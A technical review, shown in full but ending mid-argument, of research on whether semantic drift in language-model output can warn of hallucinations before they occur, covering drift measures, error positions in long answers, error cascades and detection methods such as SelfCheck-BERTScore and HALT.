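# Semantic drift as an early signal of hallucination in language models

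## What semantic drift means and what an early warning must show

Semantic drift is the tendency of a text to move away from its subject, or from the truth, as a language model writes it. Researchers had used the term, mostly in passing, about programs that generate questions and stories before Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) set out to measure drift on facts in *Know When To Stop*. They define it as a departure from the subject set by the prompt, with a growing loss of relevance, coherence or truthfulness. If the departure is gradual, some measure of it might change before the first false statement appears, and a program monitoring that measure could stop the text in time. This is hard to test, partly because people mean several different things by drift, and partly because a signal that correlates with errors may not precede them.

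A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one and adds it to the text. Unlike older text generators, it has no explicit plan of the content laid down in advance. Any mistake it makes becomes part of the input for later tokens. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) expresses this as an inequality: after an error at one step, the chance of an error at a later step is at least the ordinary chance plus a term for the shift in context.

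OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points to the first stage of training as a source of factual errors in fluent models. In this stage, a model learns to predict the next word from huge amounts of text with no labels for true and false. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but a model can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. When asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers behind the work, a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong dates.

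OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements" but doesn't specify the standard for judging them false. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give a model a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and ask where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, but one who works on general questions would call it correct. Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose stating in advance what counts as the truth (a document, a database, the real world) and which source takes precedence when they conflict. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) instead uses separate terms, with "hallucination" for a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed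 to use and "factuality" for correctness by an outside standard.

In this report, a hallucination is something a model states as fact that is either false or unsupported by its source material. The choice of standard affects how many errors are counted and can change where the first one appears.

### Four things called semantic drift

*Semantic Substrate Dynamics Theory* (2026) makes the complaint that separate lines of work track different quantities and label all of them drift. An invented example helps to keep them apart. Suppose a model writes the following about a botanist who never existed:

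> Edda Varnholt was a botanist. She grew up in Lübeck. She studied mosses. Lübeck lies on the river Trave. She won a state prize in 1951. She died in Vienna in 1970.

Suppose also that the first three sentences are right, that she never won a prize, and that she died in Graz. The last column below shows what ten more answers to the same prompt might contain.

| Sentence | True? | About her? | Ten other samples |
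|---|---|---|---|
| Botanist | yes | yes | all ten agree |
| Grew up in Lübeck | yes | yes | all ten agree |
| Studied mosses | yes | yes | eight agree |
| Lübeck lies on the Trave | yes | no | none mention it |
| State prize, 1951 | no | yes | two mention a prize |
| Died in Vienna, 1970 | no | yes | four say Vienna, three Graz, two Berlin, one Munich |

*Factual drift* is the pattern in the second column, where correct facts give way to incorrect ones. To find it, a checker breaks the text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and marks each one true or false. Spataru and colleagues then compute a semantic drift score, which measures how cleanly the text splits into a correct part and an incorrect part. The marks are not always clear-cut. In their scheme, a true but irrelevant statement can count as false. "Mariah Carey is a singer" is marked false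 in a biography of the rapper Iggy Azalea, although "Melbourne is a city in Australia" is marked true in another biography. The statement about the river Trave could be marked either way, and the position of the first error would depend on that choice.

Factual drift consists of errors, so it cannot warn of them. Computing it while the model is still on the fourth sentence would require knowing that the fifth and sixth will be false, and they do not exist yet. Spataru and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their drift point, the position of the best split. Finding it requires true and false labels, which are unavailable while the model is writing, and they use it only as a benchmark for other methods.

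*Topic drift* is growing distance between the text and the prompt, or between the text and its own beginning. The usual method converts each text into an embedding, a vector of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. It then takes the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) combines cosine distance with three other distances between question and answer and calls the result semantic drift. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) instead compares the content words in the first and last thirds of a text and subtracts their overlap from one.

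In the Varnholt text, topic drift would jump at the true statement about the river and stay low for the false ones about the prize and the death in Vienna. Real models can also drift without failing. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) altered programming tasks step by step and measured how far the model's explanations moved from the original one. A human reader notices the difference at a cosine distance of about 0.30, yet more than half of the explanations that moved at least that far came with code that still passed the original tests.

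The third thing is *sample disagreement*, which one measures by running the prompt several more times and checking whether the new answers agree with the original text. Spataru and colleagues use SelfCheck-BERTScore. For each sentence in the text, they find the most similar sentence in each new sample, average the similarities, and subtract the average from one. A high score means that the new samples contain little like that sentence.

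Semantic entropy is a related measure that groups answers by meaning. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives the example of "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think", which belong in the same group. The simplest version of the measure then computes −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples in each group. If all ten samples give the answer Lübeck, the entropy is 0. The four answers about her death, with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, give an entropy of about 1.28 (with natural logarithms).

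*HalluScan* (2026) takes high semantic entropy as a sign of possible hallucination and low entropy as a sign of factual grounding. The second inference is weaker, because a model that had firmly learned the wrong city would answer Vienna ten times out of ten, and the entropy would be 0. The error about Kalai's birthday is easier to detect because the three wrong dates differed. The method can also flag true statements. SelfCheck-BERTScore would probably mark the river sentence as suspect, even though it is true, because no other sample mentions it.

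*Hidden-state drift* occurs inside the model. A model processes each token through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model), and the hidden state is the vector of numbers it computes for that token at a given layer. As *Hallucination Basins* (2026) explains, the path of a token's state through the layers determines the prediction of the next token. Each state also carries information about the preceding text, because attention has mixed it in. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) could therefore use, as a serious baseline, a classifier that processes one token at a time and has no memory of its own.

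Researchers have studied drift in a model's internal state in several ways, and more drift does not always mean more error. *D²HScore* (2025) averages the distance between the states of adjacent layers. On a set of school mathematics problems, this average was lower for wrong answers than for right ones. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) describes an error as a movement of the state. Given a prompt about the little-known Elon Ganor, the model's later layers settled among concepts connected with Elon Musk. Both findings can hold because the two papers describe different quantities.

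*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) measures drift across tokens by comparing the current state with the state at token 100, and notes that the similarity falls partly because the story has moved on, as it should. *Drift No More?* (2025) measures drift across the turns of a conversation by comparing the model's output probabilities with those of a reference model. This is at best a proxy for internal drift, and the paper warns against treating the number as a measure of correctness.

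The Varnholt text alone can't tell us what its hidden states would show. Hidden states change at every token, whether the text is true or false. To find out which changes accompany errors, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that estimates a property from the hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training a probe to detect errors requires texts with the errors marked, but the trained probe can run on new, unmarked text.

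Only topic drift, sample disagreement and hidden-state drift are candidates for a warning, because they can be computed without knowing the correct answer. A measure's name doesn't reliably show whether it qualifies. "Semantic deviation" in *Shadows in the Attention* (2025) is the distance from a reference answer, although the name sounds like topic drift, so it can't be used when the correct answer is unknown.

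### Before, at or after the onset

The onset is the first wrong token, or the first wrong fact, reasoning step or conversational turn in studies that use those units. In this example, the false claim about the prize begins at token 40, and there are three alarms to consider.

```
token   1 ............ 28 ............ 40 ............ 52 ............ 64
                        |               |               |
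                   early alarm        onset        late alarm
                        |<- lead time ->|<--- delay --->|
                            12 tokens       12 tokens
```

If an error begins at token 40, an alarm at token 28 has a lead time of 12 tokens, and an alarm at token 52 has a detection delay of 12 tokens. An alarm at token 40 has neither. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, use a single scale, alarm position minus onset position, so early warnings have negative values. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, treats the onset as a change point in a stream of data and counts only the tokens after it. An early alarm therefore has zero delay however early it comes, so this measure suits a study of reaction time but cannot show early warning.

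There is some evidence of signals before a failure begins, though little of it concerns false statements in text. De Negri and colleagues studied answers that fall into a repetitive loop and never leave it. In two of three models, their probes' median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop; in the third, it came after. So one kind of failure can be detected before it starts, but a loop is very different from a wrong date. *HALMES* (2026) studies models that describe images, and looks for unusual attention patterns in the tokens just before a hallucinated noun.

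Other signals appear at about the same time as the error. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) finds that the first token of a hallucinated passage is far easier to detect than the tokens after it. In *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, Badu (2026) describes a system based on hidden-state drift as an "early-warning monitor", but its score crosses the threshold within about 1.2 tokens of the hallucination's onset. In the paper's example, "The capital of France is Zurich", the score spikes near "Zurich". If the figures hold up, this is prompt detection rather than early warning, but they rest on the author's own verification.

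A signal can also come too early to count as drift. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) uses only the prompt's hidden states to estimate how likely the model is to answer wrongly. This may be useful for deciding whether to answer at all, but the model has not yet generated any text that could drift, and the estimate doesn't show where in the answer an error would occur.

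Most studies report AUROC instead of any of these distances. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random wrong item above a random right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is a fair summary of how well a score separates right items from wrong ones, but it doesn't measure how early the score does so. When De Negri and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring token of each response, which usually lay deep inside the loop, almost every early warning disappeared but the AUROC did not change. They also trained probes at each layer of one model. AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but the share of tokens flagged among the 256 before the loop was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst.

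The false-alarm rate is how often a detector raises an alarm on correct text, and it means little unless it is given as per token or per answer. Itkin works with answers of about 120 tokens, and a detector can misfire at each token. To keep false alarms to 1% of clean answers, it may misfire on only about one token in 10,000. At a rate of 1% per token, about 70% of clean answers of that length would set off at least one alarm if the misfires were independent.

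### Four tests of a usable warning

A measure of drift has to pass all four of these before it deserves to be called an early warning of hallucination.

1. It must be computable during generation, from the text so far and without the truth. The semantic drift score fails, and so does a comparison of first and last thirds, since the last third does not exist until the text is finished. One of the classifiers in *External Observers May See More Clearly* reads the tokens on both sides of each word, so it too has to wait. Sample disagreement can pass, at a price: in Badu's timings, semantic entropy with five samples took 120.5 milliseconds per token against 24.1 for the model alone.

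2. It must move before the onset, and do so more often than luck would allow. An alarm that goes off at random will often precede an error that happens to come late. De Negri and colleagues therefore compare each probe with random alarms set to the same false-alarm limit, and credit the probe only with the excess.

3. Its false alarms must be tolerable at a threshold fixed in advance, on different texts from those used for the test. How many are tolerable depends on what the alarm sets off. An unnecessary look at an encyclopedia wastes a little time, whereas an unnecessary stop throws away true sentences.

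4. It must leave time for an action that helps, such as stopping, writing the sentence again or looking the fact up. Stopping the Varnholt biography at token 28 would remove both false claims and cost the reader only the river. Had the place of death been right, the same stop would have cost a true fact as well. A system that holds each sentence back until it is complete can make good use of a late alarm, by rewriting the sentence before anyone reads it. That is a repair after detection, and its success would be no evidence that drift comes before the error.

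## Where errors fall in long answers

If a model's first error usually came in its opening sentence, even a very good monitor would have almost no earlier text in which to detect a warning sign. The position of errors therefore limits how much lead time any signal could give. Spataru and colleagues set out to measure that position.

The study used models that are now old, but it is still the reference for the method. LLaMa2-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, wrote Wikipedia-style biographies of 500 people, averaging 255 tokens each. Its chat version then split each biography into atomic facts, an average of about 44, and checked them against Wikipedia, where only 45% passed.

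### The drift score, and what chance does to it

To compute the semantic drift score, one tries every place where the list of facts could split in two. For each split, one averages the share of facts before it that are correct and the share of facts after it that are wrong. The drift score is the highest average.

```
score at split k  =  ½ × ( correct facts among the first k  ÷  k
                         + wrong facts among the rest  ÷  (N − k) )

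drift score       =  the highest of these, for k from m to N − m
```

N is the number of facts, and m is the smallest number allowed on either side. A text scores 1 if all its correct facts come first. In an example with m = 2, eight facts have the marks 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, where 1 means correct.

| Split after fact | Correct before | Wrong after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 6 | 0.83 |
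| 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 0.83 |

Two splits tie with a score of 0.90. One comes just before the fourth fact, which is the first error, and the other comes after it. So a text can have more than one drift point, and a drift point doesn't always mark where the errors begin.

Spataru and colleagues expect a score of around 0.5 from a text with no clear separation, which is right if the split is fixed in advance. If a share p of the facts is correct and their order is random, then on average a share p of the facts before the split is correct and a share 1 − p of those after it is wrong, and the mean of these two shares is one half. But the drift score uses the best of all the splits, and the best of several noisy numbers tends to be higher than their average. Four correct and four wrong facts can stand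 in 70 different orders. With m at 2, the mean drift score over all 70 is about 0.65, and eight of the orders (11%) score 0.90 or more, so chance alone would produce a pattern as clear as the example above about one time in nine.

The LLaMa2-70B biographies had an average drift score of 0.78, or 0.80 without the 41 that were wholly right or wholly wrong. To test whether high scores could be due to chance, Spataru and colleagues took the biographies that scored at least 0.75, shuffled the facts in each one 1,000 times and scored every shuffle. The average probability that a shuffle scored at least as high as the original was below 0.02 according to their main text, and below 0.02% according to their appendix. Even the larger figure makes chance an unlikely explanation for those scores. But the test covered only those biographies, a little over 40% of the total, so it shows clear drift in about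 two biographies in five, which is a much weaker result than the average of 0.78 suggests.

Nor does a high score mean that the text stayed correct for long. Suppose a biography has 47 facts, of which 21 are correct, and the first three are among them. The split after the third fact then scores 0.80, in whatever order the other 44 come. (A random shuffle would put three correct facts at the front about 8% of the time, so this biography would not pass the shuffling test.)

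### How soon the first error comes

In 37% of the biographies, the drift point lay in the first tenth of the facts. This figure may be inflated, because a split near either end has only a few facts on one side, which makes its score noisier and more likely to be the highest by chance. The drift points did cluster at both ends, especially at the beginning. Raising m reduces this problem but does not remove it, and the peak in the first tenth remained when Spataru and colleagues raised m.

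Only 34 of the 500 LLaMa2 biographies, under 7%, had at least ten correct facts before the first wrong one. Ten facts take up roughly 60 tokens in these texts, so in most of the biographies the first error came far too early for a warning to precede it by as many tokens as De Negri and colleagues found before repetitive loops.

The checking method may exaggerate the pattern. FActScore, the program that Spataru and colleagues adapted, checks each fact against Wikipedia, and its standard version uses only one page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. The biography correctly states that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but FActScore marks this as an error because Flaherty's own page doesn't mention it. On 786 facts that people had checked using the whole internet,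 FActScore agreed with them 70% of the time. Zhao and colleagues' two-stage checker, which searches Google when Wikipedia doesn't support a fact, agreed 89% of the time. The later part of a biography probably contains more facts that are obscure or less directly about the subject. If so, a checker with narrow coverage will wrongly reject more facts there, which could explain some of the measured drift.

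The pattern appeared in several models. Spataru and colleagues found average semantic drift scores between 0.76 and 0.80 for two smaller versions of LLaMa2, the chat version, two Falcon models and three OpenAI models. The share of correct facts varied more, from 25% for Falcon-7B to 54% for GPT-4. GPT-4's average drift score was 0.78, the same as LLaMa2-70B's.

No one seems to have published a repeat of this measurement on models from 2025 or 2026, and it may not carry over well to them. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got over 90% of its facts right in the biographies that Zhao and colleagues collected. Those biographies covered different people and the facts were checked with a different checker, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But a text with nine correct facts in ten has no long stretch of mostly wrong facts for the drift score to detect.

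### Long summaries

When a model writes a summary, it has the facts in front of it, so its errors might be spread more evenly. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) asked four models to summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They requested short summaries of 100 to 200 words and long ones of up to 30% of the source's length. A program split each sentence into atomic facts and scored each fact from 0 to 1 by its strongest support in any part of the source. The researchers then divided every summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each.

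These results are for long summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia texts, except for the last column, which covers all eight source lengths. That column shows how far the final fifth of each summary fell below the average of the other four fifths, in points out of 100.

| Model | 1st fifth | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Last | Final drop, all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 4.0 to 12.5 |
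| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1.5 to 11.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 3.3 to 11.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 | −2.3 to 5.5 |

(The main text of the paper prints GPT-4o mini's figures under Llama's name. The table here follows the appendix, which gives each model its own.)

Only GPT-4o mini's faithfulness declined more or less steadily through the summary. Llama's and Qwen's stayed level for the first four fifths and then dropped. But at six of the eight source lengths, the last fifth of Mistral's summaries was at least as faithful as the rest. Yang and colleagues also tested Llama on scientific papers, medical papers and government reports, and found a drop at the end in each case.

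Yang and colleagues say that the effect is worse in long summaries. Their tables support this for Llama, whose average drop grows from 6.6 to 8.3 points, and for Qwen, but GPT-4o mini's drop shrinks from 9.7 to 8.4 points and Mistral's almost disappears. GPT-4o mini's long summaries were less faithful than its short ones by roughly the same amount at the beginning and at the end. This fits poorly with the idea that a model drifts a little further with every token. GPT-4o mini's long summaries of 7,000-token texts averaged 925 words and its short ones 172, so if errors built up with length, the long ones should have ended much worse relative to their beginnings.

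The way closing sentences are scored may explain the drop at the end of summaries. A closing sentence often generalises over the whole document, so a scoring method that looks for support in one part of the source at a time could mark it down even if it is accurate. Yang and colleagues found that scores for human summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, while scores for Llama's summaries of the same articles fell below 0.6. This suggests that the drop isn't common to all summaries, although the human summaries in that collection are lists of highlights, which need no closing sentence. Another of their results is stronger evidence. When Llama summarised a document in pieces and then merged the partial summaries, the final drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0. A merged summary also has an ending, so the ending alone can't explain the whole drop.

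Yang and colleagues also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. In Llama, the attention weights for the last sentence of a summary were nearly four times those for the first and middle sentences, while in Mistral the three were similar. They suggest that models increasingly attend to their own text and less to the source. That would be close to drift in the proper sense, and one could monitor it. But the comparison covers only two models, which differ in many other ways.

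Models that describe pictures show a similar pattern. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) tested three such models on 500 photographs and found that the objects they invented appeared disproportionately late in the descriptions. The paper suggests that context may be a deeper cause than length itself.

### Research agents

A deep research agent plans, searches the web and takes notes over many rounds before it writes a report, so its errors can be spread over a much longer process. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, audited six such agents by reconstructing their steps from what the providers display. They divided each run into three equal stages and linked one error to another when a later claim followed from an earlier false one or when the agent planned a step based on the false claim.

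Zhan and colleagues report two profiles, which they call early cascading and late collapse. In the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the source errors (those that later errors depended on) occurred in the first stage, which is early cascading. Salesforce's open-source agent showed late collapse, with more than 40% of its errors in the last stage.

The early profile is less striking than it sounds, because a source error has to come before whatever depends on it and would therefore tend to be early even if errors fell at random. The earlier of two random points in a run has a 1 − (2/3)², or 56%, chance of being in the first third. The reported "more than 57%" could be barely or well above that. Steps planned on false premises were also rare, making up 0.2% to 1.8% of all planned steps in the five agents whose plans were visible. The order of errors does not explain the Salesforce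 agent's late profile in the same way, though 40% is not far above the 33% that an even spread would give.

The tasks were also unusual. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of their 100 queries because two other agents had hallucinated most on them, and altered the other 25 to make them unanswerable. Errors could occur at different points on ordinary requests.

### Why later text is worse

Errors late in an answer could have at least three causes. The model might move away from the subject or the truth as it writes, which is drift in the strict sense. It might state what it knows best first and then run out of things it knows. Or an early mistake might lead it into further ones. Only the first cause clearly implies a gradual change that a monitor could use as a warning while the text is still correct.

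Zhao and colleagues designed experiments to separate them, all with GPT-4o. They first confirmed that longer answers were less accurate. When they asked for biographies, the share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500 words. For descriptions of things other than people, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

One experiment tested whether a longer preceding text makes later text less accurate. GPT-4o wrote biographies in two sections, and only the second, which was always 200 words about the person's career, was scored. As the first section, on early life, grew from 100 words to around 400, accuracy in the career section went from 92.50% to 92.26%. When the first section was about personal life instead, career accuracy rose slightly as that section grew. If GPT-4o drifted a little with every sentence, accuracy should have fallen noticeably in both cases,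 but it barely changed. This is the best evidence against drift in the strict sense, though it covers only one model and at most a few hundred words of earlier text.

To test whether models make more errors as they run out of facts, Zhao and colleagues compared 400-word answers on one topic with 400-word answers split between two. For early life and career, one pair of prompts asked for 400 words on each topic separately, and the other pair asked for 200 words on each in a single answer, in either order. Accuracy was 86.02% with one topic per answer and 88.27% with two. Other pairs of topics gave similar gains, up to 2.9 points. Total length was the same, so having to say more about one topic hurt accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also cite a 200-word biography of an Indian judge that wrongly says he became chief justice in 2009. This is a poor example, because the 100-word version had already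 dated his term from February 2010, so the longer version was not adding a new detail.

The older biographies fit this account. Spataru and colleagues found that drift scores for very well-known people had a single peak, while scores for less well-known people split into two groups. The researchers suggest that the model either had learned a few facts about the less well-known person and gave false ones after those, or had such vague information that it mixed correct and false facts from the start. A biography of the rugby player Steve Cummins gives one correct fact, followed by invented clubs and honours. They also found other patterns, as in a biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand that kept repeating the phrase "She is a former" and went on to call her a former Miss Universe. The model may have started repeating the phrase because it ran out of facts, but the repetition itself seems to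 have kept it going.

Accuracy also need not fall gradually. In GPT-4o's biographies, 97.1% of the facts in the first sentence were right, compared with 92.0% in the second and 90.8% across everything after the first. Most of the drop came between the first and second sentences, before a monitor designed to detect a slow decline would have had anything to compare.

### Whether errors breed errors

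Zhao and colleagues found only a weak link between one mistake and the next. They marked each fact in a biography 0 if supported and 1 if not, and computed how strongly each mark correlated with later ones. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring facts and close to zero between facts further apart.

They also planted errors. For example, when GPT-4o wrote that Harrison Ford was born on July 13, 1942, they changed the date to July 14, 1943 and let the model continue. Accuracy fell by half a percentage point in the next sentence, but over the rest of the text it was slightly higher than without the planted error (91.2% against 90.8%). A wrong birth date is a weak test, though, because very little else in a biography depends on it.

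Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, got a seemingly opposite result. They asked three models, including Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, 200 obscure factual questions and kept 111 answers in which later claims built on a wrong fact. When they corrected that fact and had the model continue from there, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

This result does not show that the first error caused about half of the others, because replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked just as well. Sadi and colleagues found that 60.8% of those continuations had no further error, against 54.6% with the correct fact, a difference well within chance. The continuations were about equally long in every case. When asked for the fact on its own, the models answered correctly in only 2 of 111 cases. So the falsehood of the first fact did not cause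 the later errors. The models lacked knowledge of the subject, and most of them would have made an error somewhere whichever fact came first.

Part of the improvement may also come from how Sadi and colleagues selected the answers. They kept only answers in which the model elaborated after its mistake, so nearly all of them contained later errors, and almost any new continuation would look better by comparison. They raise a similar possibility, that some of the later claims were independent inventions that a new beginning happens to produce less often.

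In their other experiment, an earlier falsehood mattered a great deal. They placed a false statement, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, among true ones and asked models about it. Pythia-2.8B, a small attention-based model, repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases. Mamba-2.8B, which was trained on the same data but processes context without attention, did so in 566. Attention models repeated falsehoods even about facts they had answered correctly without the text. The prompts encouraged this, since their worked examples asked for answers from the text alone. Still, the results suggest that a model that has written a wrong fact will probably repeat it if the same fact comes up again.

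These results are compatible if errors spread mainly to claims about the same detail. Naming the wrong prize can lead a model to give the wrong year and the wrong reason for the award, but need not affect what it says about the person's place of death. This spread is a reason to catch the first error quickly, but it doesn't show whether any warning sign came before that error.

### Position as a rival to any signal

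The best-supported explanation for late errors in biographies is that the model runs out of facts. Late errors in long summaries may have a different cause, perhaps that the model relies less on the source as the text goes on. In both cases the risk of error tends to rise later in the text, which can help users decide how long an answer to ask for or which part to check first.

When errors fall late in an answer, warning signals are harder to test, because any quantity that rises steadily with length will correlate with errors whether or not the two are related. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows this problem for whole answers. Wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones, and simple length statistics often matched or beat far more elaborate hallucination detectors. A drift measure should therefore have to beat a token count. The fairest test would compare wrong facts with correct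 facts at the same position in other answers. An alarm is also more likely to precede a late error by chance, so the comparison with random alarms matters most in long texts.

Position curves can also mislead because they average over many texts. Suppose there are ten biographies of ten facts each, where the first has one correct fact followed by nine wrong ones, the second has two correct facts followed by eight wrong ones, and so on up to the tenth, which is entirely correct. Their average accuracy falls steadily from 100% at the first fact to 10% at the last, even though the first nine each switch abruptly from correct facts to wrong ones. A monitor could not use the averaged curve to predict where the next biography will switch.

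## Whether drift measures track errors

A monitor needs a measure it can compute from a single biography, and that measure should at least differ between correct and incorrect text. Most studies of drift and hallucination test only for this difference, by computing a measure on finished answers and then comparing it with truth labels.

### Sampling the text again

Spataru and colleagues measured factual drift using truth labels, then looked for a signal that doesn't need them. The best they found was SelfCheck-BERTScore, which they took from SelfCheckGPT, a set of detection methods from 2023. It relies on the idea that when a model writes a biography again, it will repeat facts it has learned but will probably change invented ones. A sentence's score is one minus its average similarity to the closest sentence in each new biography. Using more than three new biographies brought little improvement.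 The similarity measure, BERTScore, uses a second language model to turn each token into a vector. It pairs every token with the most similar token in the other sentence and averages the similarities of these pairs.

Here are three sentences about the botanist Edda Varnholt, with invented similarities.

| Sentence | Best match in sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist (true) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
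| She won a state prize in 1951 (false) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| She died in Vienna in 1970 (false) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The prize stands out because two of the samples contain nothing like it. The place of death hardly stands out, even though sample 2 has Graz and sample 3 has Berlin, because those sentences differ from the original by only one word.

Spataru and colleagues computed the score for all 4,516 sentences in their LLaMa2-70B biographies and correlated it with the sentences' factual accuracy. The correlation was −0.41, so sentences with higher scores tended to be less accurate. This is a clear signal across thousands of sentences, but the score is a poor basis for judging any single one. A straight line fitted to the scores would account for about 17% of the variation in accuracy. If both quantities were normally distributed, the lower-scoring of two randomly chosen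 sentences would be the more accurate one about 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

Some of the correlation may come from differences between people rather than between sentences. When Spataru and colleagues tried a fixed cutoff of 0.5, the first sentence was already above it in more than half of the biographies, and the highest first-sentence scores belonged to the less well-known people. If the score were high throughout an obscure person's biography and low throughout a famous person's, the pooled sentences would still show a correlation, because the model makes more mistakes about obscure people. But the score would not change within a text, so it could not show where the text becomes inaccurate. Spataru and colleagues report only the pooled correlation of −0.41. A correlation computed within each biography, at matched positions, would show how much of that figure is useful to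 a monitor.

### Reading the model's hesitation

Spataru and colleagues found little correlation between accuracy and three measures of a model's uncertainty: the entropy of the next-token probabilities, the variance of that entropy, and the likelihood of the sentence. These measures use probabilities the model already produces at every token, while running the prompt again takes a lot of compute. Sampling each sentence five times and averaging the results didn't improve the correlation.

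Part of the problem may be that averaging over a sentence mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts. A model writing that Varnholt received a prize in 1951 may give similar probabilities to "received" and "won", which doesn't affect whether the sentence is true, and also to several different years, which does.

*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) keeps the sequence instead. For each token, it records the log probabilities of the chosen token and 19 leading alternatives, along with five quantities computed from them, such as the chosen token's rank and the change in how evenly the model splits probability between that token and its strongest alternative. A small neural network reads this series forwards and backwards and estimates the probability that the answer contains a hallucination. The network learned from labelled data, about 60,000 answers already marked right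 or wrong.

The table compares HALT with simpler detectors on a mix of tasks, using token probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B. Scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives right and wrong answers equal weight. A detector that always gave the same verdict would score 0.33.

| What the detector uses | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Average token likelihood | 0.34 |
| Average change in hesitation | 0.48 |
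| Whole-answer statistics, with training on labels | 0.43 |
| The wording alone, with training on labels | 0.62 |
| The series read forwards, with training on labels | 0.60 |
| The series read both ways, with training on labels (HALT) | 0.67 |

Average likelihood is nearly useless here, as it was for the biographies. Networks given the full series do far better than those given only summary statistics, so the order of the values clearly matters. Answer length doesn't explain this advantage, since it predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.56, against 0.72 for HALT. But a classifier given only the words got most of the way to HALT's score, so outperforming summary statistics is not a demanding test. HALT's advantage over that classifier was larger on kinds of task that neither was trained on.

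None of this shows that hesitation builds up before an error, because the labels apply to whole answers. Shapiro and colleagues leave detection during generation to future work. Their network gains seven points from reading backwards as well as forwards, which a monitor can't do while the answer is still being generated. They suggest that the signs of a hallucination are often easier to recognise in retrospect. Even the forward-reading version had the complete answer before it made its prediction.

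A further complication is that other models wrote most of the answers, and Llama only supplied the probability it would have assigned to each token. Shapiro and colleagues also ran a smaller test on text that Llama had generated itself, where the AUROC was 0.90 on questions about a supplied passage, 0.65 on questions in a conversation and 0.59 on news summaries. The same detector can therefore be excellent or barely useful depending on the task. Performance also varied by model, with macro-F1 falling from 0.67 to 0.54 when they applied the Llama-trained detector to probabilities from Qwen2.5-7B. Guessing labels at random in their true proportions would score 0.51.

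### A wrong fact in the right frame

Topic drift, the distance between embeddings, takes even less compute to measure and requires no access to the model. Marín (2026) argues in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* that topic drift can catch only some errors, and that we can tell in advance which ones.

The argument is based on how sentence encoders, the programs that produce embeddings, are trained. Training pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes the others apart. Whether two texts count as related depends on the words and contexts they share, and a false statement can share nearly all of these with a true one. Marín's example is the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Sydney and Canberra fit equally well in topic, grammar and kind of name, so there is no reason to expect the encoder to place one farther from the question than the other.

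Suppose an otherwise accurate biography opens with "Edda Varnholt, born in Lübeck in 1902, was a botanist who studied mosses", but she was born in 1912. Correcting the year changes one word but not the subject, grammar or vocabulary, so the embedding would hardly move. Rewording the sentence without changing any facts would probably move it more. A drift threshold low enough to catch the wrong year would therefore probably also flag accurate paraphrases.

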